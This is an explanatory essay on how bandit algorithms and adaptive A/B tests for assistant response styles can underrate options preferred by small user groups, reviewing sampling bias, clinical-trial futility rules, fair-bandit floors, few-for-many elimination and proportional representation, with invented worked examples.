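A learner can underrate an option this way without dropping it. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) considers an option whose results average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the first average was positive but only once more if it was negative. If the first average is +1, the ten new results bring the expected final average down to 2/12, or about 0.17, but if it is −1, the single new result raises it only to −0.67. Across all possible starts, the expected final average is −0.14, and 59% of learners end up below zero.

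The bias grows with the variability of the results. On a five-star scale, it would hurt a style that a few people love and many dislike more than a bland style with the same average. Denrell shows that the problem partly remains even when learners weigh all their evidence correctly. Their estimates are right on average, but most learners still underestimate the option when good early results lead to more trials.

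Averages can also be biased upward. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) explains that stopping a test as soon as an average crosses an upper boundary makes the average too high, because the test tends to end on a lucky streak. A launch test that ends when the new prompt looks good enough will therefore overstate the prompt's quality. Denrell's proof points to a related problem with retesting. If a developer collects extra ratings only for styles that started badly and averages them with the old ones, those styles will look better than they are, so the developer should judge them by the new ratings alone.

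*Challenges in Statistical Analysis of Data Collected by a Bandit Algorithm* (Williams, Nogas and colleagues, 2021) reports simulations of Thompson sampling, which tries each option in proportion to the current probability that it is the best. When two options were equally good, a standard test wrongly found a difference up to 13% of the time instead of the intended 5%. When their true success rates were 45% and 55%, the test detected the difference 56% of the time, compared with 80% when the options had equal numbers of trials. A test adjusted for the algorithm's behaviour brought false findings back to 5% but detected the real difference only 17% of the time, so adjusting the analysis afterwards can't make up for ratings that were never collected.

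Confidence intervals reduce the risk of an unlucky start. In Nie and colleagues' simulations, an algorithm that used intervals produced less bias than one that simply followed the current leader. But an interval around the pooled mean protects B only against an unlucky sample of raters as a whole. If the first four minority users happen to dislike B, its interval still mostly reflects the other 96% or so of the raters, so the developer has no reason to notice that the minority sample was unlucky.

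### Many small groups

Checking every group separately can reveal a minority's preference, but it can also turn up false ones. With eight ratings per style from the 2% minority, B would be ahead of A in about 96% of samples, given the group's true preferences, so the ratings contain a strong hint. But if the developer also checks groups that have no preference, where each style satisfies half of the users, B will lead by at least four satisfied users out of eight in about 4% of those groups by luck. If the developer checks 20 such groups, the chance of finding at least one such lead is 54%, and it would look much like the real minority's lead.

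To keep the 5% limit across 20 groups, the developer can replace 0.05 in the formula for r with 0.05/20. This raises the minority's requirement from 37 ratings per style to 67. For 100 groups, it would be 82. The correction therefore adds fairly few ratings per style, even for many groups. Requiring every group to supply its own ratings is a larger burden, because splitting users more finely leaves fewer in each group.

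### Trials that drop a treatment only if it fails in every subgroup

Medical researchers have faced this trade-off with higher stakes. I-SPY 2, a breast cancer trial that ran from 2010 to 2022, tested many drugs at once and expected some to work only against certain tumours. It sorted patients into eight subtypes using three tumour markers, then judged each treatment in ten overlapping groups, including one for all patients. *Adaptive Randomization of Veliparib–Carboplatin Treatment in Breast Cancer* (Rugo, Olopade and colleagues, 2016) sets out the rules. The trial dropped a treatment for futility only if its predicted chance of success in a later 300-patient trial was below 10% in all ten groups. A treatment moved on to further testing if that chance reached 85% in at least one group. The trial assigned no more than 120 patients to any treatment.

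The combination of veliparib and carboplatin shows why the groups mattered. The 72 patients who received it all had tumours of the HER2-negative kind.

| Patients | Estimated rate of no remaining cancer at surgery, with the combination | Same rate with standard treatment | Predicted chance of success in a later trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| All HER2-negative | 33% | 22% | 53% |
| Triple-negative | 51% | 26% | 88% |
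| Hormone-receptor-positive | 14% | 19% | 8% |

Across all patients, the combination did too well to be dropped but not well enough to advance. It met the threshold for advancing among triple-negative patients. Among hormone-receptor-positive patients it fell below the futility threshold, but that could not end testing for everyone else. The trial also adjusted each patient's chances of receiving a treatment based on how well it was working in that patient's subtype, so a treatment could continue where it helped without being given as often to people it didn't help.

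Berry, who designed the I-SPY 2 trial, reports in *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* (2025) that nine of its 23 experimental treatments advanced. Berry counted a success as a false positive only if nobody in the successful group would benefit. This lenient standard is reasonable to copy when the aim is to avoid losing something valuable, because keeping a style for a slightly too broad group is a smaller mistake than keeping a style nobody wants.

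The trial's statistical model also shared information between subtypes. Rugo and colleagues report that 39 patients without hormone receptors received the combination, but the model's estimate for them was as precise as one based on about 46 patients without sharing. Sharing information this way could help with small groups of users if their tastes follow a common pattern. If a group's tastes go against that pattern, the model will pull its estimate for that group towards those for the other groups.

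I-SPY 2 is weaker evidence when groups are very small. More than half of the patients on the combination were triple-negative, and laboratory tests identified them before treatment began. If a group made up 2% of patients and patients arrived at random, a cap of 120 would allow only two or three people from that group. A developer who copies the futility rule without checking the numbers would be relying on a sample too small to protect such a group, even though the rule sounds protective.

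In *Should I Stop or Should I Go*, Adam, Yin and colleagues (2023) studied the opposite mistake, a pooled test that lets a harmful treatment continue. They simulated trials of 2,000 people with one check halfway through. The treatment harmed 10% of participants, by as much as one standard deviation, and had no effect on the rest. A common stopping test ended fewer than 20% of these trials, because a large effect on a tenth of the participants is a small effect on average. The same dilution hides the benefit of B when styles are tested on pooled data.

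Their method, CLASH, does not require the groups to be specified in advance. It first uses recorded characteristics, such as age or device type, to estimate how likely the treatment is to be harming each participant, without using that person's own result. It then gives more weight to the people who are probably being harmed and runs an ordinary stopping test. On data from a company's test of a software update, with users in eight regions, CLASH stopped after 40,000 participants, while the pooled test stopped after 60,000.

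That is a far larger sample than most style tests have. CLASH did poorly in simulated trials of 200 people, which contained only 10 to 20 results from the harmed group at each check, and also when there were hundreds of recorded characteristics. More fundamentally, it can only find groups that those characteristics help to predict. Adam and colleagues designed it to stop harmful treatments and leave decisions about benefit and futility to future work. It could plausibly be used to keep a minority style from being dropped, but that use is untested.

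### A minimum per group and its price

A workable rule starts with the smallest difference the developer would regret missing. The table shows how many ratings each group must then supply for each style, and how many randomly chosen raters are needed to collect that many, using the same simplified formula as before.

| Smallest gap worth protecting | Ratings per style from the group | Random raters per style, 8% group | Random raters per style, 2% group |
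|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 37 | 463 | 1,850 |
| 0.30 | 82 | 1,025 | 4,100 |
| 0.20 | 185 | 2,313 | 9,250 |
| 0.10 | 738 | 9,225 | 36,900 |

These figures are minimums. With exactly 37 ratings per style, the minority's intervals would overlap by chance about half the time. Doubling the figures raises the chance that the intervals separate to roughly 95%.

The developer drops a style only when every named group has reached its minimum number of ratings and the style has clearly lost in each group. The rule needs some tolerance for small differences, or near-duplicates will survive almost indefinitely. Majority users prefer A to C by only 0.02, and separating the two would take about 20,000 ratings per style. If the developer instead drops C once it can't plausibly beat the best style by more than 0.10 in either group, about 560 ratings per style are enough with an 8% minority.

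The rule also keeps bad styles in the test for longer. A test based only on the pooled ratings would drop D after 228 ratings. Waiting until the 8% minority has also rejected D in favour of B takes about 590. The extra 360 or so answers in style D leave about 65 more users unsatisfied than style A would have. Denrell and March make the same point about protections against the hot stove effect in general, which also make people persist with poor options.

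How hard it is to gather enough evidence from a small group depends mostly on whether the developer can find its members. Suppose 388 pooled ratings were enough to drop style B, but the 2% minority is still 29 ratings short of its minimum. Collecting those ratings from random users takes another 1,462 answers in style B and leaves about 200 more people unsatisfied than style A would. If the developer knows who belongs to the group, 29 style B answers to its members are enough, and those members benefit from getting B. Their ratings of A can come from its ordinary use as the default. Recruiting members directly is almost always better when it is possible.

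When the group is unknown, the developer can still decide how small a group to plan for and collect enough random ratings to include it. Those ratings will contain the evidence, but finding it takes several ratings from each person, or characteristics that predict taste, such as whether someone often asks for shorter answers. An easier safeguard is to keep showing every style at a low rate. *Algorithm for Adaptive Experiments that Trade-off Statistical Analysis with Reward* (Li, Nogas and colleagues, 2021) compares ways of doing this, including a cap on how often the algorithm may choose the leading option. Leaving B at 5% of traffic spreads the ratings over a longer period but does not reduce the number needed, and collecting the 29 missing ratings would take about 29,000 users.

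Some tests are too small to meet even the minimum of 37 ratings per prompt from a single group. The smallest budget in the prompt-selection experiments was about 300 trials for 100 prompts, and the minimum would take 3,700. If the 100 prompts are variations on four styles, the developer can instead require 37 ratings per style, or 148 in total. This assumes that the variations are similar enough for users to react to the style rather than the particular prompt.

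If a group can't reach its minimum before the decision is due, the developer should record the style as untested for that group rather than as a failure. If the style needs only an instruction, the developer can save the instruction and test the style later with new ratings.

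## What happens to a small group that shares a learning algorithm with a large one

A bandit algorithm acts on ratings as they arrive, so each user's rating changes what the next user sees. A small group that shares the algorithm with a large one may benefit from what the algorithm learns from the large group's ratings, or may get worse answers because of them. Researchers test this by comparing how the small group does in the shared system with how it would do if the same algorithm served only that group.

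### Regret and minority regret

Regret is the reward an algorithm loses compared with always choosing the best option. After T rounds, with one user per round, it is

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu^*_t - \mu_t\right)$$

where μ*ₜ is the expected reward of the best option for the user in round t and μₜ is the expected reward of the option the algorithm chose. Minority regret is the same sum over only the rounds in which the user belongs to the minority. If the algorithm soon stops making mistakes, regret levels off at a constant. If it repeats the same mistake forever, regret grows in proportion to T. Regret that grows like √T or log T lies in between, and the loss per user shrinks towards zero.

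The measured loss depends on which option counts as best. Suppose the invented assistant gives a million answers and its algorithm, which ignores groups, settles on style A. It then loses nothing relative to the best single style for everybody, but relative to each user's own best style it loses 0.45 on each of the 80,000 answers to minority users, for a total minority regret of 36,000. If the algorithm served only the minority and dropped styles by the simplified interval formula used earlier, it would discard A, C and D after 37 to 47 ratings each and lose about 50 in total.

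Almost all of that difference comes from the pooled goal. In *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018) ask whether a majority can harm a minority even without a pooled goal, when the algorithm knows each user's group and a single policy is best for everyone.

### Two bridges

In their example, a navigation service sends drivers to one destination over either of two bridges, without knowing which is better. The majority, 95% of drivers, can reach only the top bridge. Of the minority, 95% can reach only the bottom bridge and 5% can reach either. The algorithm can therefore choose a bridge for only one driver in 400. The better bridge has an expected reward of 1/2, and the other has an expected reward of 1/2 − 1/√T.

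The algorithm, LinUCB, adds a bonus to each option's average reward and picks the option with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as observations accumulate, so the algorithm favours options with fewer observations. In a run of a million drivers, about 950,000 majority drivers cross the top bridge, while about 47,500 minority drivers have to take the bottom one. With the smallest bonus that the proof allows, the final bonus is about 0.008 for the top bridge and 0.034 for the bottom. The gap between these bonuses outweighs the true difference between the bridges, which is only 0.001, so drivers with a choice mostly go over the bottom bridge.

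Without the majority, the top bridge is the one with few observations, and the same drivers take it. The majority's presence raises minority regret from a constant to the order of √T if the top bridge is better, and lowers it from the order of √T to a constant if the bottom bridge is better.

No algorithm can always come close to the better of LinUCB's two results, with and without the majority. Raghavan and colleagues prove that if each bridge is equally likely to be the better one, any algorithm has an expected minority regret of at least the order of √T. This is because detecting a difference of 1/√T takes on the order of T observations, so the evidence is still weak when the run ends.

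The growth rate makes the harm sound larger than it is. In a run of a million drivers, about 2,500 have a choice, and each loses 0.001 by choosing wrongly. Their total loss is at most about 2.5, compared with 36,000 for the invented minority whose group the algorithm ignored.

In *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, Baek and Farias (2021) call the example somewhat pathological because it makes the bridges more alike the longer the planned run is. They show that if the difference between the bridges stays fixed and the run continues indefinitely, the majority's presence can only help when regret is measured in multiples of log T. The harm occurs in the early rounds, so this result is less reassuring for a developer who drops styles after a short test.

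Raghavan and colleagues also find that the harm nearly disappears if the options vary enough from round to round, even for an algorithm that always picks whatever currently looks best. Their result requires small random variation in every feature the algorithm uses. An answer's length may vary this way, but a yes-or-no feature such as whether the answer uses style B doesn't.

### Who pays for exploration

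Baek and Farias study how groups share the losses from trying options that turn out to be bad. In their simplest example, two groups of equal size each have a good option of their own, worth 0.5 to one group and 0.7 to the other. Both groups can also use a shared option, which is worth 0, but the algorithm hasn't learned that yet.

Each trial of the shared option adds 0.5 to total regret with a user from the 0.5 group and 0.7 with a user from the 0.7 group. The 0.5 group also needs more trials, because it takes more evidence to show that an option is worse than 0.5 than to show that it is worse than 0.7. Under the assumed random variation, the 0.5 group needs (2/0.5²) log T = 8 log T trials, and the 0.7 group needs (2/0.7²) log T ≈ 4.1 log T. The 0.5 group's trials provide enough evidence for both groups, so total regret is lowest when all of them are run on the 0.5 group.

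An optimistic algorithm ends up doing this without being told to. While the algorithm isn't trying the shared option, the option's average plus bonus slowly rises. When the total passes 0.5, the algorithm tries the option on the next user from the 0.5 group. The result lowers the total again, so the total almost never reaches 0.7.

| Regret, in multiples of log T | 0.5 group | 0.7 group | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
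| Each group learns alone | 4.00 | 2.86 | 6.86 |
| Lowest total regret | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Nash bargaining | 2.98 | 1.43 | 4.41 |

Sharing an algorithm saves 2.86 in total, and the 0.7 group gets all of it. Baek and Farias prove a general version of this for groups that differ in which options they can use. If one group's best option is worth less than every other group's, any policy that minimizes total regret leaves that group no better off in the long run than if it had learned alone.

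Their remedy is based on John Nash's theory of bargaining. They measure how much regret each group saves compared with learning alone, then choose the policy that maximizes the product of these savings. The product is zero if any group saves nothing, so the policy gives every group a gain whenever that is possible. In the example, the 0.7 group takes on about a quarter of the trials. Total regret rises by 10% in the long run, and it rose by 4.7% in a simulation of 3,000 rounds.

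They also calculated the effect for dosing the blood thinner warfarin, using records of about 5,700 patients. With patients grouped by race, the bargaining policy raised the saving for the group that gained least from sharing from 7.6 to 24.6 units of regret, while lowering the total saving by only 0.8%. With patients grouped by age, it lowered the total saving by 6.1%. The loss was much larger in random examples where one group could use every option and each of the others only two, with a median of 33% of the total saving for three groups and 52% for fifty.

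The disadvantaged group in this theorem is the one whose best option is worth least, and it need not be small. In the invented example, it would be the majority, whose best style satisfies 70% of its users, compared with 85% for the minority. If style D satisfied half of the users in both groups, each trial of D would add 0.20 to expected regret with a majority user and 0.35 with a minority user. A policy that minimizes total regret would therefore try D on majority users rather than minority users.

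The groups have nothing to share about style B, because the majority's ratings don't reveal what the minority thinks of it. The theorem is more worrying for a small group whose best available answer is still poor. Speakers of a dialect that the model handles badly could be in this position.

### Fairness to options and fairness to users

Many other papers on fair bandits protect the options rather than the users, which makes sense when the options are people. Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, have loan and college applicants in mind, and Patil, Ghalme and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem*, mention advertisers and crowd workers who should each get some share of the business. Response styles aren't owed fairness for their own sake, so a developer would borrow these rules only because protecting a style might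 protect the people who like it.

Joseph and colleagues require that, with high probability, the algorithm never favours a worse option over a better one, so it has to choose two options equally often until their confidence intervals separate. If A's interval overlaps C's and C's overlaps B's, the algorithm chooses all three equally often, even if A's and B's intervals no longer overlap. Once no chain of overlapping intervals connects an option to the leader, the algorithm drops that option permanently.

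On the invented pooled ratings, successive elimination would drop B after about 710 ratings per style. Under the chaining rule, C keeps B connected to A until each style has about 1,020 ratings. This gives B longer to recover from an unlucky start, but the rule still drops it. If the minority makes up only 2% of users, the chain breaks after about 520 ratings per style, when the minority has supplied only about ten of the 37 ratings it needs.

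The delay also keeps D in the test, because D's interval overlaps B's. D would otherwise have left after 228 ratings, and its extra answers leave about 140 more users unsatisfied than answers in style A would. These losses rise steeply with the number of options. Joseph and colleagues prove that with k options, an algorithm that obeys their rule may need on the order of k³ rounds before its average regret becomes small, compared with k for ordinary algorithms. For a test of 100 prompts, that is a million rounds instead of a hundred, ignoring constants.

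The same rule works well if the developer applies it to the minority's ratings alone, mainly because the two groups' records are then separate. B separates from all the other styles after about 47 ratings per style, and the algorithm then drops the others for that group.

### What a 5% floor costs

An exposure floor guarantees each protected option a minimum share of the trials. In the version by Patil and colleagues, the guarantee holds after every round. If an option falls behind its quota, the algorithm tries it next. Otherwise, an ordinary bandit algorithm chooses. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates* (2019) describes a simpler method that reserves fixed slots in the schedule for each option.

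A floor keeps ratings of B arriving, which neither successive elimination nor the chaining rule can guarantee. But it permanently reduces the number of answers that satisfy users, by the floor multiplied by the gap in pooled means and the total number of answers. With a 5% floor for B and a million answers to random users, 50,000 answers are in style B. At a gap of 0.102, about 5,100 fewer answers satisfy their users than if everyone got A, which lowers average satisfaction by half a percentage point.

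The floor does little for the minority directly. Its members get B only 5% of the time, which raises their satisfaction from 0.40 to about 0.42. Who receives the 50,000 answers matters much more.

| Who receives the answers in B (invented numbers) | Change in satisfied majority answers | Change in satisfied minority answers | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random users | −6,900 | +1,800 | −5,100 |
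| Only majority users | −7,500 | 0 | −7,500 |
| Only minority users | 0 | +22,500 | +22,500 |

All three rows meet the same 5% floor, so they are equally fair to style B, but their effects on users are very different. If only majority users receive B, the developer doesn't learn what the minority thinks of it. A useful floor has to specify a number of trials with each group.

Celis, Kapoor and colleagues (2018) do set limits for each kind of user in *An Algorithmic Framework to Control Bias in Bandit-based Personalization*, but their purpose is to stop a news feed from showing each reader only one political side. A known Republican, for example, might get at least 25% Democratic-leaning articles. They argue that the rule of Joseph and colleagues is too strong, because it protects individual items when only types of content matter, and too weak, because it still lets each kind of reader end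 up with a single type. Such limits could backfire for styles. Once the minority has B, a 5% floor for A within that group would only give its members answers they like less.

Another approach, used in *Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits* (2021), gives each option exposure in proportion to its merit. If merit were measured by the pooled means, B would get about 24% of the answers and D about 21%. Average satisfaction would fall from 0.676 to 0.610, a loss of 66,000 satisfied answers per million. The developer can reduce the loss by choosing a steeper measure of merit, but a small floor for B alone would lower satisfaction much less.

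A floor also barely slows the search for the best pooled style. In *Fair Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, Russo and Vannella (2024) derive how many more trials an algorithm needs when every option must get a minimum share. By their formula, a 5% floor for B adds about 5% to the trials needed in the invented example, where most trials go to telling A from C with or without the floor.

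With 100 prompts, a 5% floor for each is impossible because the floors would add up to 500%. *Simultaneously Achieving Group Exposure Fairness and Within-Group Meritocracy in Stochastic Bandits* (Pokhriyal, Jain and colleagues, 2024) instead sets floors for groups of options and divides each group's share according to merit. If the 100 prompts are variations on four styles, a floor for style B is enough to keep some version of it in use. The developer should then judge merit within B by the minority's ratings, or the algorithm may favour whichever version the majority minds least.

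For most tests, a temporary floor seems to be the best trade-off. If every user rates the answer, showing B in 5% of answers collects 37 minority ratings of B after about 9,250 answers, with about 47 fewer satisfying answers. For a 2% minority, it takes 37,000 answers, with about 255 fewer satisfying ones. Doubling these amounts makes a clear result much more likely. The developer can then use the evidence to decide whether to offer B to the group, instead of keeping the floor indefinitely.

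### Unknown groups, changing tastes and missing ratings

The group results of Raghavan and colleagues and of Baek and Farias assume that the algorithm is given each user's group. Developers often have to guess it, and even fairly accurate guesses may not be enough. If a classifier labels 90% of each invented group correctly, more than half of the users it labels as minority are majority users, because the majority is so large. Among all users labeled as minority, B still beats A, but by 0.11 instead of 0.45, and separating the two styles takes about 570 ratings per style instead of 37. At 80% accuracy, the two styles nearly tie.

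The proofs also depend on preferences staying the same. But people may get used to a style, or start to want it when they use the assistant for something else, which is a reason to keep a small floor after the test. At 0.5%, B would still receive about 400 minority ratings per million answers, and about 510 fewer answers would satisfy users. Those ratings would eventually reveal a large change in taste, but not quickly.

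Finally, the algorithms take the measured reward as the goal and receive it every time they try an option, but most users of an assistant don't rate most answers. If only one answer in fifty gets a rating (an invented figure), the temporary 5% floor for the 8% minority must last for about 460,000 answers instead of 9,250, and it loses about 2,400 satisfied answers instead of 47.

The ratings a developer does receive can also be biased against a group. *Group Fairness in Bandit Arm Selection* (Schumann, Lang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lender that learns from down payments, which may understate how well one group of borrowers will eventually repay. The paper's algorithm estimates and removes the bias, but it has to assume that the groups are equally good on average. A developer has no reason to assume that two groups of users are equally satisfied. If minority users rate everything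 low, comparing styles within the group removes the problem. But if they rate only B low, perhaps because its prompt produces a clumsy imitation of the style they want, more trials of the same prompt won't correct the score.

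## Elimination rules that keep a good option for each group

Ranking the invented styles by pooled mean keeps A and C, which leaves the minority 0.43 short of its best option. This is the worst of the six possible pairs by coverage loss, the largest such shortfall for any group. Choosing the pair with the lowest coverage loss keeps A and B, which gives every group its best option.

A developer who knew the true numbers could choose the best pair directly, but one who has only ratings has to estimate how well each pair serves each group and how well that group's best style would have served it.

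### Few-for-many elimination

*Few-for-Many Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Objective Bandits* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents two algorithms that search for a few options to serve many objectives. An objective can be anything on which every option has a score, and here it is the average satisfaction of one user group. A developer can weight the objectives, but weighting groups by size largely brings back the pooled goal. If only one of the invented styles can ship, a developer would choose B with equal weights, but C, just ahead of A, with weights of 0.92 and 0.08.

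The first algorithm, GFM-Elim, is for developers who already know which objectives can share an option. The developer sorts the objectives into bundles, and for each bundle the algorithm finds the option whose largest shortfall on any objective in that bundle is smallest. For example, a product with six user groups might have one style for the three groups that listen to answers and another for the three that read them. If each group has its own bundle, the algorithm looks for each group's favourite.

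The second, AFM-Elim, needs only the number of options to keep. It compares all sets of that size, and the winning set determines which objectives share an option.

Both algorithms work in rounds:

1. For each objective, the algorithm keeps a benchmark set of options that might still be the best there. It also keeps a list of candidates that might still be the final answer. In GFM-Elim the candidates are single options for each bundle, and in AFM-Elim they are whole sets.
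2. It tries every option that is still in a benchmark set or a candidate until each observed mean is very probably within ε of the true one. The margin ε is 1/2 in the first round and halves in each later round.
3. The highest observed mean for each objective becomes its benchmark. Any option more than 2ε below it leaves that benchmark set.
4. The algorithm calculates an optimistic and a pessimistic coverage loss for each candidate.
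5. It drops a candidate if the candidate's optimistic loss is larger than the smallest pessimistic loss among the candidates.
6. It stops when one candidate is left, or one for each bundle.

With equal weights, the two losses are

$$\text{optimistic} = \max_m \left[b_m - v_m - 2\epsilon\right]_+ \qquad \text{pessimistic} = \max_m \left[b_m - v_m + 2\epsilon\right]_+$$

where b is the benchmark for objective m, v is the observed mean of the candidate's best option there, and the plus sign turns negative values into zero. The margin is 2ε because the benchmark and the candidate's own mean can each be off by ε.

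An option that is no longer a candidate can still be needed as a benchmark. Suppose the developer can ship only one of the invented styles. The algorithm rules out shipping A in round four but keeps testing it in round five, because the majority's loss under B is measured against its satisfaction with A.

### One round on the four styles

Suppose the developer wants two styles and accepts a 5% chance of error, and every observed mean equals the true one. In the first three rounds, the margins are too wide to remove any pair. In round four, ε is 0.0625, which requires 1,157 ratings per style from each group. The benchmarks are 0.70 for the majority and 0.85 for the minority.

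| Pair (invented numbers) | Coverage loss | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Result of round four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | Kept |
| B and C | 0.02 | 0 | 0.145 | Kept |
| B and D | 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.275 | Kept |
| A and D | 0.40 | 0.275 | 0.525 | Dropped |
| C and D | 0.40 | 0.275 | 0.525 | Dropped |
| A and C | 0.43 | 0.305 | 0.555 | Dropped |

The pair A and B has the smallest pessimistic loss, 0.125. Only the three pairs without B have an optimistic loss above 0.125, so every remaining pair includes B, the minority's favourite. This calculation doesn't use the minority's size.

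Round five, at 4,857 ratings per style from each group, removes the pair B and D. The algorithm then has to choose between A and C as the partner for B, although A and C differ by only 0.02 for the majority. This takes until round eight and about 341,600 ratings per style from each group. A developer would do better to stop after round five and keep A and B, whose pessimistic loss is then 0.0625. The bounds hold for all rounds at once, so stopping early doesn't invalidate them.

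These requirements far exceed the 37 minority ratings per style that separated A from B under the simplified interval formula. Part of the increase comes from using bounds that hold across all styles, groups and rounds, and part comes from the jumps between rounds. The rule also compares two losses, each with its own margin of 2ε. With the simplified intervals, the rule would need about 185 ratings per style from each group to drop every pair without B.

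### Sample cost and experiments

Xue and colleagues prove that both algorithms find the right answer with the chosen confidence, and they prove an upper limit on the number of trials this takes. The number of trials for an option grows with the inverse square of its relevant gap, so halving the gap requires about four times as many trials. The relevant gap depends on whether the option is needed longer as a candidate or as a benchmark. The upper limit grows only logarithmically with the number of objectives.

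In their simulations, each objective had a specialist with a true score of 1 and a near-specialist that scored slightly lower. Each bundle of objectives also had one representative that scored 0.8 on all of them. The representatives were the right options to keep because there wasn't room for every specialist. An older approach, which first identifies the best option for every objective, needed more and more trials as the near-specialists' scores approached 1. The new algorithms were almost unaffected, since it hardly matters which specialist is the benchmark if neither will be kept. The tie between A and C is different because resolving it determines which pair is best.

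They also used Adult, a dataset of census records, to choose two of 12 income classifiers that together would serve 15 demographic subgroups well. AFM-Elim found the best pair in all 100 runs. It used about half as many trials as a version that kept testing every classifier, and about a third as many as the older approach.

In another test, the algorithms made no errors in 200 runs each, even though their settings allowed errors in up to 20% of runs. They are therefore quite conservative, and a developer who copies their settings will collect more ratings than needed for the stated confidence.

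### Ratings that inform only one group

Each trial in these experiments returned a score for every objective at once. This is realistic for classifiers, since a developer can test each one on records from all 15 subgroups. But a user's rating of an answer gives information only about the groups that user belongs to. Xue and colleagues leave such partial feedback to future work.

The difference matters most for small groups. With full feedback, round four would take 1,157 trials per style. If raters arrive at random and each belongs to one group, collecting 1,157 minority ratings takes about 14,500 trials per style with an 8% minority and 57,850 with a 2% minority. The number of trials also no longer grows only logarithmically with the number of objectives, because each new group has to supply its own ratings.

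In a simulation with 32 separate groups, GFM-Elim needed about one thirty-second as many trials as separate runs for each group, because each trial informed all 32. This saving, one of the largest reported, disappears with user ratings from groups that don't overlap, because each rating informs only one group. The algorithm can still save trials by ignoring ties that don't affect the answer.

*A/B/n Testing with Control in the Presence of Subpopulations* (2021) models arrivals more realistically: each user comes from one group, and the groups arrive in known proportions. But its method compares each option with a control using a weighted average over the groups, so it isn't designed to find a set with a good option for each group. Here too, recruiting group members directly avoids most of the wait for them to arrive.

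### Bandit problems with groups of options

Some bandit papers use "group" to mean a set of options. *Max-Min Grouped Bandits* (Wang and Scarlett, 2021) looks for the group whose worst option is as good as possible. This makes sense for a package of products that one bad item would spoil, or for a set of computers that has to wait for its slowest machine. If we applied this criterion to pairs of invented styles, using their pooled means, it would choose A and C, whose lower score is 0.659, over A and B, whose lower score is B's 0.574. But a user with a choice of two styles doesn't have to use the worse one.

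Shahverdikondori, Badri and Kiyavash (2025), in *Best Group Identification in Multi-Objective Bandits*, judge each group of options by its best score on each objective, which is much closer to coverage. If one vendor offered A and B, it would score 0.70 for the majority and 0.85 for the minority. A second vendor offering C and D would score 0.68 and 0.45, so the first would win on both. A version that weights the majority score by 0.92 and the minority score by 0.08 would compare average satisfaction when every user gets the better of a vendor's two styles, which is 0.712 for the first vendor and 0.662 for the second. The method assumes that each option belongs to only one group, so it suits a choice between ready-made menus better than a search through all pairs.

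### Greedy cover

AFM-Elim has to keep a list of possible sets, and the number of sets grows quickly. There are six ways to choose two of four styles, but about 75 million ways to choose five of 100 prompts. Xue and colleagues therefore add a faster method based on set cover, the problem of covering a list of items with as few sets as possible.

The method sets a tolerance for loss, and a style covers a group if the group's loss under that style is within the tolerance. The algorithm picks the style that covers the most groups, then the style that covers the most remaining groups, until every group is covered. It begins with the smallest tolerance and raises it until the number of chosen styles is small enough. In the invented example, a tolerance of zero already gives A and B. If the developer instead fixed the tolerance at 0.15, B alone would cover both groups, and the algorithm would stop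 without adding A, even though the product has room for it.

The faster, greedy method may keep more options than the developer asked for. With 15 groups and a target of two styles, it can return up to seven. When the task was to choose four of 64 options, the exact method, AFM-Elim, compared all 635,376 possible sets in 0.8 seconds and used 2,784 trials. The greedy method took half a millisecond, but it used 21,184 trials and returned 12 options. Those 12 had no coverage loss, compared with 0.20 for the best four. Since trials on users cost much more than a second of computing, the exact method is preferable until there are too many sets to compare.

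Greedy cover can also work from individual votes, without any named groups. The developer first picks the style that satisfies the most people, then the style that satisfies the most people who are still unsatisfied. In the invented example, A comes first and leaves 32.4% of users unsatisfied. The next pick depends on how much the styles overlap in whom they satisfy, which can't be determined from the group averages. If each user's reactions to the styles were independent, C would satisfy another 20.8% of all users and B another 19.3%, so C would come next. If A and C please nearly the same people, C adds almost nobody and B comes next. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs each person to rate several styles.

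Moondra and colleagues also use votes to choose complementary models, but they count a portfolio as good even if it leaves a set share of votes uncovered. If that share is 5%, the portfolio could leave out a 2% minority entirely.

### Proportional representation

Some rules from voting theory also choose a set of options from individual approvals and protect groups that are large enough. In *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) compare such rules for picking a few opinions to represent everyone in an online discussion. The basic condition is called justified representation. When k options are selected for n users, it fails if at least n/k users all approve the same option but none of them approves any selected option.

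The threshold makes this a weak safeguard for small groups. If the developer keeps two styles, the rule protects only groups that contain at least half of the users. The developer would have to keep 13 styles to protect an 8% minority and 50 to protect a 2% minority. This is because proportionality entitles 8% of users to only 0.16 of a place when there are two. Coverage loss with equal weights, by contrast, counts a named group's shortfall in full, however small the group is.

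A stricter version, balanced justified representation, also assigns each selected option an equal share of the users. Hafid and colleagues add a preference for options with different supporters, which discourages near-copies. Their procedure fills the places one at a time. In the invented example, it would choose A first. No other style would then have enough support among the remaining users to qualify for the second place, so the procedure would fill it at random, avoiding close copies of A where possible. If only C counted as a close copy, B would get the place half the time.

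They tested the rules on discussions about the right to protest, with 105 to 307 participants per question. On the two most divisive questions, choosing the most widely approved opinions represented users no better than a random choice, and sometimes worse. Their own rule usually did best with two or three opinions. Each participant had voted on only a few opinions and a model filled in the rest, but the findings also held on a second dataset with complete votes. However, the summary of how well political groups fared uses the median group, so it could look good even if one small group got nothing.

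### Lexicase selection

Lexicase selection, a method from evolutionary computing, preserves specialists in a different way. Evolutionary programs improve a population of candidate solutions by repeatedly choosing parents and altering them to produce new candidates. To choose each parent, lexicase selection puts the test cases in random order. It keeps only the candidates that do best on the first case, filters those on the second, and continues until one candidate is left or the cases run out. If several remain, it picks one at random. A candidate with a very poor average can therefore be chosen if the cases it does best on come first.

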